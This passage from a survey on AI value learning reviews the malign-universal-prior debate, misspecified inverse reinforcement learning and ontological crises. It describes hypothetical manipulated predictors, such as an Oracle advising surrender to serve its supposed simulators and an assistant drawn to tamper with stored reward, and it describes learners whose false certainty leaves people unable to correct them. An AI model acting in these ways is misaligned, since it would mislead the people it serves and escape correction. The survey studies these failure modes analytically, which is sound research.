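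In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, disputed the fourth premise. The program's output goes onto a tape that nothing in the simulated world can read, so the inhabitants get no evidence about what is written there. In his example, a small machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, about 10^38, and the inhabitants cannot narrow them down, however intelligent they are. Cohen also thought that inhabitants who believed their simulation would continue only while it matched somebody's data would have a strong reason not to disrupt the match.

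Christiano answered with a story about our own civilisation. We discover that our physics is a tiny Turing machine, suspect that we exist inside somebody's calculation, and spend a tiny fraction of our resources on influencing it. We write messages in star-sized clumps of matter or in the highest-energy events in the universe, and we build vast numbers of cameras. Almost every possible output rule would miss all of these, but almost every rule would also miss the one camera on Earth that the honest program has to read, whose data is an obscure magnetic pattern on a moving disk. Christiano thought that people trying to be read would do far better than people who happened to build a camera.

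Only the comparison between the two program lengths matters for the prior, so Cohen's point about ignorance does not settle the question. He replied that at each step of the story the inhabitants act on a wild guess, which sensible agents would not bother to do. Neither side calculated the lengths, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

### Why value learning is more exposed than prediction

A malign hypothesis loses weight when it makes a false prediction. If it predicts a 5 with near certainty and a 2 appears in the log, its weight may never recover. A cautious predictor can use this by asking a person whenever two plausible hypotheses disagree strongly, so that the answer lowers the weight of whichever was wrong.

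Whether the method works depends on how much more prior probability the malign hypothesis has than the correct one. If the ratio is 2^30, the predictor would have to consider hypotheses a billion times less probable than its top one. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was 2^100 or more, which would make the method hopeless.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the problem is even worse for value learning, because a learner does not observe a person's values. A malign hypothesis can predict every observation correctly and mislead only about what the observations mean. Kosoy compared this to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose neighbours are all actors. In the kitchen example, the correct hypothesis is that the householder rates onion soup highly because she likes it. A malign hypothesis might be that she is a character in a simulation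 who only pretends to have human tastes and really wants whatever the simulators want.

No rating she enters can distinguish between the two hypotheses. Even if the assistant asks her whether she is pretending, both predict that she will laugh and say no. More data eventually protects a predictor, but it can't help the assistant tell these hypotheses apart.

Evidence could not count against Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner in section 2 either, but that planner was at most a few bits simpler than the sensible account, and nobody had designed it. If Christiano's fifth premise is right, the Truman hypothesis may have a much higher prior probability than the truth, and somebody will have chosen its false values to serve their own ends. If the premise is wrong, the extra story about simulators makes the hypothesis longer and so lowers its prior probability, as one would hope.

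### Taylor's sequence of fixes

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor tried to repair the prior without narrowing it. Her test case is a person who will think in a sealed room for a year, then type out conclusions. The people outside give a learner the data so far and ask it to predict those conclusions, so that they can act on them a year early.

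Taylor started with the anthropic update, in which simulated agents can reason from the fact that a Solomonoff learner is processing this data. The learner cannot make this update because it shares AIXI's Cartesian blind spot, described in section 3. A naturalized learner lacks that blind spot, so it could make the same update and remove the agents' advantage.

But such a learner would have to infer which physical computers are processing its data, and aliens could build some of them. They could guess the data the learner has seen, build a great many copies of the learner, and feed each copy that data followed by a manipulative message. If they guess well, aliens run most of the learners in the universe with this history, so the learner should predict that the message comes next.

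Taylor argued that the aliens in these set-ups could use real people on real planets, so a learner that can detect and disregard simulated people could still be manipulated. With whole galaxies available, the aliens could keep "zoos" of planets much like those where life evolves naturally, and use tiny robots to influence what the person in the room types.

A natural Earth still differs from a zoo Earth in how much of the universe it can affect, so the learner could weight each possible location by its importance. But it would have to know what is important before it had learned anything, for instance which regions of space people could live in. If it overvalued some worthless region, the aliens could give their zoo planets access to that region and recover their advantage. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the weights right, and reported that Christiano was too.

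Kosoy replied that nobody has to set the weights by hand. An agent with the correct utility function will act as if it is on the natural Earth, because its actions matter most there. A value learner, however, does not have the correct utility function yet. It might learn one by inverse reinforcement learning, but aliens who can corrupt its beliefs about the person it watches can also corrupt the goals it infers. The fix is therefore circular for a value learner, which would need the correct utility function to protect the process of learning it.

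Kosoy suggested learning only what the person is trying to achieve during the period when the honest and malign hypotheses agree about the person's behaviour. For the householder, those goals might be a stocked larder and money in the bank. This would help against a hypothesis that predicts strange behaviour later, but it seems to offer little against one that differs from the honest hypothesis only about what the behaviour means. Kosoy's later remedy, a model class of physicalist hypotheses, is one of the designs in section 9.

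### Penalising computation

Taylor's last idea was to limit the learner's computing power. People can predict one another quite well without thinking about aliens, so a limited learner might have to concentrate on the person it is predicting.

The best-known way to do this is the *speed prior* of Schmidhuber (2002), who objected that the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that is extremely hard to compute. His alternative favours data that a program can produce quickly. In a simplified version, a program of L bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^-L / t, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit. If a model of the room took 10^15 steps and a model of a zoo planet with its keepers took 10^45, the second would have to be about 100 bits shorter to have equal weight. BoMAI's penalty on memory in section 3 is a related idea.

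Taylor doubted that it would work. A hypothesis about a zoo can use abstract reasoning about how likely Earth is to be in one and what the keepers would probably want, without having to simulate the zoo. Such reasoning can be both short to write down and quick to run.

A commenter challenged this, asking how the abstract reasoner could know what the aliens would make the person type without simulating them, and why "an Earth that aliens control in a certain way" would ever get more weight than "an Earth that nobody controls". The second question is hard to answer unless there are a great many zoos, each about as easy to specify as the natural Earth. On the first, Taylor's doubt seems reasonable up to a point, since her own essay draws conclusions about zookeepers without simulating any. But those conclusions are very general, and a hypothesis that has to print a particular manipulative message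 needs far more specific ones.

A harsher penalty may do better. Christiano observed that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same learned numbers in many places, as image-recognition networks do when they apply one pattern detector across a whole picture. Without it, training has to set separate numbers correctly for every step of the computation, so a long chain of reasoning about simulators would need a correspondingly long description. Taylor thought it worth asking whether the argument extends to networks that do share weights. A large enough network with shared weights could run the Game of Life, which brings the original problem back.

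### What a tight bound leaves out

A designer cannot exclude every hypothesis that contains a reasoner, because the real world contains billions of reasoners, including the householder. The designer needs to exclude the hypotheses in which a reasoner wants to influence the learner, but nobody knows how to recognise these from a program's code. Limiting the computation a hypothesis can use is a substitute, but it also excludes other hypotheses.

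In a discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter pointed out that a limit on running time would usually rule out the true laws of physics, because our universe takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. Another commenter did not see this as a problem, since most science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that need little computation, and a learner could do the same. The first commenter replied that if a learner's hypotheses are not meant to describe reality, there is less reason to expect them to hold in new situations or to be free of goals of their own.

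For a value learner, being unable to model the laws of physics matters less than being unable to model the householder. Taylor worked out her argument with an ordinary human brain, so any computation limit high enough to allow a full model of someone like her also allows abstract reasoning about zoos. A limit that reliably excluded such reasoning would reduce the assistant's model of the householder to something like a table of average ratings, close to the behaviorist genie of section 4, and the assistant could no longer tell politeness from pleasure. An intermediate limit might still be worthwhile because it could exclude full simulations of civilisations, which need far more computation than a model of one person, and leave the abstract arguments with only a modest advantage or none.

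### Objections and replies since 2024

The blog post *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) disputes the third premise. It argues that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can influence the Solomonoff prior but cannot reason about it, because no computer can calculate it and so they cannot run it or simulate anyone who does. At most they can study people who use a practical approximation. But anyone who needs answers in a reasonable time will choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it predicts anything is extremely slow. The post concludes that the inhabitants cannot influence these practical approximations, even though they can reason about them.

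A commenter replied that one can often manipulate a process without being able to reproduce it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what makes officials trust an adviser without reproducing the government. nostalgebraist answered that the approximations here are nested, because each simulated user of the prior would be considering programs that contain further users. A small error at each level might change the result completely. The other side pointed to chess programs that play well even though they assume random moves deep in the game. Both sides accepted that nobody had worked out whether the errors here would change the result or be harmless, as in chess.

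Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, considers the Solomonoff prior a distraction. In his story, people ask a truthful superintelligent Oracle whether their President will be happier in ten years if they go to war with an alien neighbour or give in to its demands. The people would almost certainly win the war. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation run by somebody who will reward one answer. It guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and advises surrender.

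Matolcsi argues that the people's main mistake was asking for a probability instead of asking about expected value. If the Oracle is in a simulation, very little depends on its answer, whereas in the real world the fate of whole planets does. A decision-maker who weights each possibility by its stakes will mostly act as if the situation is real. This resembles Taylor's importance weighting, and it is equally hard for a value learner to use before it knows the stakes.

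Cole Wyeth, whose work with Hutter on AIXI appeared in section 3, had been sceptical of the malign prior argument but conceded part of it in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Under a Solomonoff prior, it is surprising that the learner's data comes from a sensor on a computer and not from the inside of a star, and a universe full of agents who target computers would explain this. Wyeth still thought the attackers faced many obstacles. Their universe must be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly early, because a very late date takes many bits to specify. The inhabitants need enormous computing power, a strong wish to influence other universes and perhaps some way to coordinate with rivals. He guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

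In the comments, a defender of the prior again cited its error bounds, arguing that even a version limited to programs of a certain length and running time will make only a limited total of errors compared with the best program in the class. The reply was that the bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. A malign hypothesis can predict perfectly for twenty years and then make all its allowed errors on one question. If the householder has handed over control of her country by then, it hardly matters that the hypothesis loses its weight the next morning. The bound does protect people who can check every important prediction and recover from a mistake.

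### Idealised inductors and trained networks

Nobody can build a learner that uses the Solomonoff prior, because the prior is incomputable. *Learning Universal Predictors* calls this a significant barrier and lists the speed prior among the approximations. Interest in the Solomonoff prior has nevertheless revived, and Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly cite it as a possible part of the explanation for why deep learning works. If trained networks did approximate it closely, the malign-prior argument would be more pressing.

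There is good reason to doubt that neural networks inherit the problem in this form, because a network does limited computation for each output, and training adjusts it step by step without comparing every possible universe. Among the argument's proponents, Matolcsi wrote that probably none of it matters in the real world, at least in the intermediate term. Christiano came to think that the prior's malignity was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it requires a learner much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, and a developer would want to avoid building one anyway.

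A more ordinary version of the worry is that training might produce a network that has its own goals and predicts well because doing so serves them. This version involves no aliens, and the evidence for or against it has to come from experiments on networks, since the length of programs that simulate universes has no bearing on it. Kosoy's point about values also holds without the aliens, and a limit on computation will not remove a mistaken account of a person's wishes that takes as little computation as the true one.

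## What happens when the true explanation is outside the model class

A designer who restricts the model class may exclude the true hypothesis. The learner is then *misspecified*, meaning that no hypothesis in its class is true. Bayesian updating doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the hypotheses in the class with one another. As evidence comes in, the learner grows more confident in whichever one predicts the evidence best, even if it predicts poorly.

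Suppose the householder dislikes onion soup but is very polite, and presses 5 on 70% of the evenings it is served. The assistant's two hypotheses are that she loves the soup and presses 5 on 90% of evenings, or that she dislikes it and presses 5 on 40%. The designer did not anticipate anyone this polite. Each 5 multiplies the odds that she loves the soup by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each lower rating divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Starting from even odds, after 100 evenings with 70 fives, the odds are about 20 to 1 that she loves it. After 500 evenings in the same proportion, they are about 3.5 million to 1.

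The usual measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts is its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, which is zero for a perfect match. Here it is 0.154 for "loves it" and 0.184 for "dislikes it". The difference is small, but it compounds with every rating, so more data makes the assistant more confident in a false conclusion.

### Right predictions and wrong values

Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique from section 1 for inferring goals from behaviour, often runs into this problem. The learner looks for the reward function that best explains a person's recorded actions, given her alternatives and the consequences of each action. To do this it needs a *behavioural model*, which section 2 called the planner.

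In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans list several mistakes such a learner can make about a person. It may assume that she could have taken actions that were unavailable to her, and conclude that she chose not to. It may also overestimate what she knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Lang and Forré's proposal in section 4, to model what an evaluator believes, is aimed at the second kind of mistake.

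Their main example is procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it reduces her reward by 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much she values having finished. Finishing late is slightly worse than finishing early, so a perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random errors is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. An assistant relying on this learner might remove the paper from her calendar on day seven. When she writes it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to randomness, and its estimate of her reward returns roughly to where it started. A second learner, whose model class also includes people who overvalue immediate rewards, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

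A learner can predict behaviour almost perfectly and still infer the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. The hypothesis that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. If it assigns boring work a probability of 0.99 each day, it assigns the full record a probability of 0.99^99 × 0.01, or about 0.0037. The hypothesis that she is working towards the goal has the right values, but if small errors about her schedule reduce the probability it assigns to each day's action to 0.94, it assigns the full record 0.94^100, or about 0.0021. The evidence then favours the wrong values by 1.8 to 1.

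An account that captures the real mechanism does not always predict better in practice. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the correct account to predict better eventually, because someone working towards a goal does the boring task differently from someone doing it for fun. But they point to the history of language modelling, where models that predicted each word from the preceding ones did better than models that included the tree structure linguistic theory attributes to sentences.

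### Noisy rationality

The random slips in Alice's case come from the most common behavioural model, *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It gives a person's choice of action a the probability

P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a)),

where R(a) is the reward for the action and β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best option. When actions have later consequences, R(a) becomes the total reward she can expect from then on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

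Suppose the householder takes onion soup 70% of the time and tomato 30%. Dividing one probability by the other gives 0.7/0.3 = exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward between the soups. Therefore

gap = ln(0.7/0.3) / β = 0.85 / β.

From the same behaviour, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 0.85, and one that assumes β = 5 infers a gap of 0.17. The designer's assumption about her reliability therefore determines how much she seems to care.

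This error is harmless if it is the same everywhere, because all the gaps then shrink or grow by the same factor and the ranking of plans doesn't change. But people are more careful about some choices than others. Suppose she chooses between two soups absent-mindedly, with a β of 1, and between two wines attentively, with a β of 5, and in both cases picks her favorite 70% of the time. Her preference between the soups is five times as strong as her preference between the wines, but a learner with a single β infers that they are equally strong.

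### Options the person never had

An error about which options a person considered can reverse the preference a system infers, whereas an error about β changes its size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheap, plain pack that contains more. A robot that models her as having compared both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

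Suppose β is 2 and the robot considers two hypotheses: she values the plain pack 1 unit more than the flashy one, or 1 unit less. If she had seen both packs, she would buy the flashy one 12% of the time under the first hypothesis and 88% under the second, so each purchase favours the second by 7.4 to 1. After five shopping trips, the robot favours the wrong order by 22,000 to 1. In fact she had only one option and would have taken it whatever she wanted, so her purchases carried no information about her tastes.

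Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulated grids, where a person demonstrates a route and a robot infers how she feels about lava and long journeys. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which routes the robot thought she could choose from, then compared the robot's performance with what it would have achieved by making the same inference from the correct set. When the best route was available to the person and each set contained some routes missing from the other, the robot's average loss was almost zero. When the best route was not available to her, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's set included all of hers, and 2.06 if each set contained routes missing from the other. The largest loss in that last condition was 24.7. The median loss was zero in every condition, so the averages reflect a few very bad cases.

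The results were worst when the person chose the poorest route in the robot's set. The robot then treated every other route as one she had rejected, and inferred that she wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that such mistakes do no harm on average under two conditions. The person must give the same feedback whichever set of options she has, and her having one set while the robot assumes another must be as likely as the reverse. Each case in which the robot's error hurts is then matched by one in which it helps by the same amount. These conditions exclude the cases that matter most, where the missing option would have changed her choice. Freedman and colleagues advise assuming that people have a wide range of options, since the robot's set is then more likely to contain something worse than what the person picked. This doesn't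 help in the peanut example, because the shopper's only option was already the worse one.

### Whether small errors stay small

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so a value learner is safe only if it can infer nearly correct values from a nearly correct model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that misspecification may be manageable if this holds, but practically insurmountable otherwise.

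Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one result on each side. Their learner picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely, and they assume that the data would identify the true parameters if the behavioural model were correct. The bad news applies to any task with continuous actions, such as choosing how long to simmer a soup. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who

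- differs from the model by less than the tolerance in every situation and for every reward function,
- would find each observed action the most likely one to take, and
- has true reward parameters so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, she might behave slightly unusually when simmering for exactly 31.4 minutes but normally at 31.3. The change is too narrow to affect the overall divergence, but the learner's estimate depends on those points. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

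The good news requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of the probability of any action must curve downwards at a rate of at least some constant c, so it can't have two separate peaks. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model,

where the average covers the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward error. The condition sounds natural, because making chocolate more rewarding should never push a chocolate lover towards vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

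They also derived upper limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be very loose. Suppose a person chooses among four actions, with rewards no larger than 1, and discounts by 0.95 per step while the learner assumes 0.90. The limit is then 80. A model that gives every action at least a 1% chance can't diverge from anybody's behavior by more than 4.6, so the limit is no use in this case.

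Their experiments are more encouraging than this arithmetic. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over chance events or were still learning the task. Small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the experimenters moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards a network trained to imitate these players, the reward error fell steadily. However, the learner had to infer only one number in each task, such as the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways to be wrong. A householder's values have many more dimensions.

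### Discount rates and the order of plans

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked whether a learner with unlimited data but the wrong behavioural model still learns a reward function that ranks plans as the true one does. Their results cover environments with finitely many states and actions.

A learner that assumes the person is perfectly rational has no guarantee under any misspecification. If the learner instead assumes she is noisily rational, and she tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often, the learned reward function has the same best plans as the true one, whatever the exact pattern of her mistakes. To get the full ranking of plans right, this learner can be wrong only about β, as the soup calculation would suggest. Neither learner has a guarantee if it is wrong about the discount factor or the consequences of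 actions.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The householder can give up a payment worth 900 units of reward today for one worth 1,000 tomorrow. If her discount factor is 0.90, tomorrow's payment is worth 900 to her today, so she is indifferent. A learner that assumes 0.91 infers from her indifference that tomorrow's payment is worth 989, because 0.91 × 989 is about 900. This error of 11 units is much larger than the soup preference of 0.85. Multiplying both payments by a thousand would leave her just as indifferent and make the error a thousand times larger. Her behaviour can't reveal how large the payments are, so close discount factors don't limit the error.

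*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures this error as a distance between reward functions, from 0, when two functions rank all plans identically, to 1. It proves that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible. At that distance, the two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. Both results assume that the learner's behavioural model ignores changes to the reward that don't affect the ranking of plans, as most sensible models do.

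A further theorem shows that if the behavioural model is continuous, so that similar rewards lead to similar behaviour, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce an error of any size up to 1 in the inferred reward. This holds whenever the class of rewards includes all those of some fixed overall size. For example, two people might each get the same large reward whatever they do, but one has a tiny preference for onion soup over tomato and the other has the reverse. They would behave almost identically but rank the soups in opposite orders.

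Hong and colleagues measure error by the plain distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this places a reward function far from a copy of itself multiplied by 100, although the two rank everything alike, and counts two tiny rewards with opposite signs as close. The objection is fair, but Skalse and Abate's own measure doesn't account for how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. It can count confusing two soups as the worst possible error, even when the person is nearly indifferent between them.

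The theorems are also about guarantees. A learner has no guarantee if even one possible person would fool it, so we can infer little from them about how often real people would.

Skalse and Abate note that limiting which reward functions the learner considers hardly affects the positive results. But the negative results may fail, because each depends on a pair of reward functions that the learner would confuse, and a restriction could remove every such pair. For example, if the householder cared about only one event, such as dinner arriving, her discount factor would no longer affect which plans were best, and an error about it would do no harm. This example works only because her wishes are so simple. In the later paper they add that the true reward has to stay inside the restricted class, which is hard to ensure. A designer who knew people's values well enough to draw that boundary would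 already know much of what the learner was meant to find out.

### When a richer human model makes things worse

Making the human model more realistic is a natural response to misspecification, but it can backfire. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied a case where this happens. A *literal* person does what she wants, while a *pedagogic* person acts to teach a watching robot what she wants. Suppose a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to work out whether walking on the grass is too. If it is, a literal person walks on the grass half the time, but a pedagogic person always does, to show the robot that it is allowed.

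Two robots start at even odds that grass is allowed, and the person then takes the pavement. The robot that assumes she is literal lowers the probability to one third, while the robot that assumes she is teaching lowers it to zero. If she was just walking, the second robot has become certain on little evidence.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any task where person and robot share the same payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes she is pedagogic. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because her teaching can only improve on her literal behaviour. A literal robot is also the best possible partner for a literal person, so it does at least as well with her as a pedagogic robot would. The proof assumes that people's attempts to teach do improve the outcome.

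The test used data from 60 online participants who moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which carried a points penalty. The literal robot was better at working out which colours were penalised when participants were just playing. Surprisingly, it also did slightly better when they were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' moves more accurately but was no better at inferring which colours were penalised. This seems to be partly because only 70% of the teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one.

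Milli and Dragan also constructed a small example in which a model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring values. In a kitchen version of this example, nine guests with known tastes try the soup, and two models each give the probability of every response from a guest who likes it and from a guest who dislikes it.

| Guest | Number of guests | Frank model | Polite model |
|---|---|---|---|
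| Likes it, asks for more | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Likes it, says "very nice" | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Dislikes it, says "very nice" | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Dislikes it, leaves some | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The frank model makes the nine responses four times as probable as the polite model does. Now suppose a learner has to infer the guests' tastes from their responses, starting from even odds. Only "very nice" is ambiguous. The frank model leaves the odds even, while the polite model makes dislike twice as likely, which is the true proportion among the three guests who said it. The probability of getting all nine tastes right is 0.125 with the frank model and 0.148 with the polite one. (The paper prints a lower figure for the second model, but its own tables give 0.148.)

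The frank model matches the guests' responses exactly, but it does worse than the polite model because the learner started at even odds when six of the nine guests disliked the soup. The polite model's error happens to cancel the error in those starting odds. Correcting one part of a misspecified learner can therefore make its conclusions worse if another part is still wrong.

Another option is to let the learner work out people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, motivate this with a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before it is due and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, as people usually do. A noisily rational model cannot distinguish this from overestimating the work and wanting to finish even later. If the designer builds in the wrong bias, such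 as a preference for immediate pleasure, the learner may infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant trying to help her might delete her draft so that she can write it again.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, then used it to infer their rewards. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem (section 2), they had to assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the learner knows the true reward in some tasks or people are close to optimal. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. That loss comes from the networks of 2019 and may shrink with better ones, but the added assumptions will still be needed.

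Some evidence favours detailed human models. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person who has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes more. A learner that knows she is an optimist can therefore learn more from her than from a rational person. The paper also found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves, which agrees with the experiments of Hong and colleagues. Better human models usually help in simple tasks, but no theorem guarantees this for a learner with several errors at once.

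### False certainty and correction

A mistaken learner would be less dangerous if people could still correct it. In Yudkowsky's example in section 1, the programmer could overturn a belief the machine held with 90% confidence by typing a single sentence, because the machine was uncertain and treated the programmer's words as evidence. A misspecified learner can lose that uncertainty without enough evidence to justify it, which would make it harder to correct.

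Checking with a person before acting is useful because the plan may be bad. If the assistant thinks a plan has a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and the householder would veto it if it were harmful, asking her first prevents an expected 3 units of harm. After 500 polite ratings, the assistant puts the odds at 3.5 million to 1 in favor of her loving onion soup. Asking whether to make it again now prevents only about 0.000003 units of expected harm, so even the slight bother of interrupting her outweighs the benefit.

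She can still object without being asked. Suppose the assistant's model says that she would tell it to stop making the soup 90% of the time if she disliked it, and 1% of the time by mistake if she loved it. Her first "stop" divides the odds that she loves the soup by 90, leaving them at about 39,000 to 1. If the assistant treats each request as independent evidence, it takes four requests to make dislike the more likely explanation. If the designer had excluded every hypothesis in which she dislikes the soup, no number of requests would convince the assistant that she does.

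A learner whose model class excludes the true explanation can become as certain as one with an accurate model. Both would then see little point in asking people what they want, and the odds they assign don't show which of them is right. This matters particularly for assistance games (section 9), which rely on the machine's uncertainty about human wishes to make it defer.

### Noticing that nothing fits

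The assistant has evidence that something is wrong, but the odds between its hypotheses don't show it. If "she loves the soup" were true, the assistant should have seen about 450 fives in 500 evenings, give or take 7, but it saw 350. A learner that tests its best hypothesis against the data, as well as comparing it with its rivals, would reject both and could stop acting on either.

The clearest sign that the true explanation is outside the model class is an event that the class rules out completely. If a person chooses an option that the learner had modelled as unavailable to her, Freedman and colleagues suggest that the learner should fall back on some safe default behaviour. They also propose that a robot could check its list of the person's options with her before drawing conclusions.

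A learner can get a graded version of the same signal by estimating β instead of fixing it. Suppose the two soups differ by 1 unit of reward under every hypothesis in the class. A 70/30 split then implies a β of 0.85, but a 52/48 split implies a β of 0.08. Taken literally, a β that low means the householder chooses almost at random, but she may instead be choosing by something the class leaves out, such as which tin is easier to open. A learner that treats a very low β as a sign of a fault in its own hypotheses would stay uncertain where the learner in the soup example above reached odds of millions to one.

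The signal can come late. Alice's learner was confident in its false conclusion for days before it explained her behaviour as noise and gave the conclusion up. A learner with a low β also gives the householder's corrections little weight, because it treats her choices as random. The estimate helps only if the designer makes the learner hand over control when the fit is poor, rather than just learn less from her.

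A good fit is much weaker evidence about the model class than a poor one. If the shopper buys the flashy peanuts every time, the robot's wrong hypothesis predicts her choices perfectly and β comes out high. The soup example would also pass the test if the designer added the hypothesis that she loves the soup but gives fives only 70% of the time. This hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as the true explanation but gets her taste backwards. A test that does reveal a misfit doesn't supply the missing explanation. An assistant with no model of the feedback channel might notice that its predictions fail on Tuesdays, but it could not trace this to the network until somebody enlarged its model class.

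## What happens to learned goals when the model class is enlarged

The household assistant needs a larger model class to trace its failed predictions on Tuesdays to the home network, one in which a number can change between the panel and the log. Suppose the assistant learned under the old class that its goal was high ratings. In that class, the key the householder pressed and the number in the log could never differ, so learning the goal didn't require distinguishing them. In the new class they are separate variables, and "high ratings" could refer to either. If the assistant settles on the number in the log, it adopts the stored-reward model of section 3 and has a reason to tamper.

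This is a small case of what de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. If the agent's goal refers to these and the agent replaces its model, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, it needs a new definition before it can plan.

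A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI's goal is defined this way, using a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a much wider range of utility functions, but these are still functions of the agent's history of actions and inputs. De Blanc found the approach unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, for which any signal is only a proxy.

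### Translating a goal between two small models

De Blanc's own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving between states after each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has a utility function U for the old states. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each new state s a probability distribution over old states t, and then sets

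U_new(s) = the sum, over all old states t, of φ(t | s) × U(t).

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map from the old states to the new ones, and looks for a pair that lets each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Corresponding states should also give similar sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as small as it can.

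He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column applies that map to a different goal, standing in the old third place.

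| New place | Corresponding old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent still walks to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal's target was the third place in the old corridor, which was both third from the left and next to the right end. No place in the new corridor is both, and the map sends the agent to the one next to the right end. Whoever set the goal may have meant the one third from the left, but the method can't take this into account because it compares only the structure of the two models.

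The treatment of the middle place is also arbitrary. Suppose the old second place was worth +100 and the third -100. The middle place would be worth about +0.7, and its sign would depend on the difference between 0.503 and 0.496, which has no basis in the corridor. The program also found several different solutions from different starting points. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He suggested that a programmer could translate the goal into a family of models before switching the agent on, but this helps only with changes the programmer foresaw.

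### The diamond maximizer

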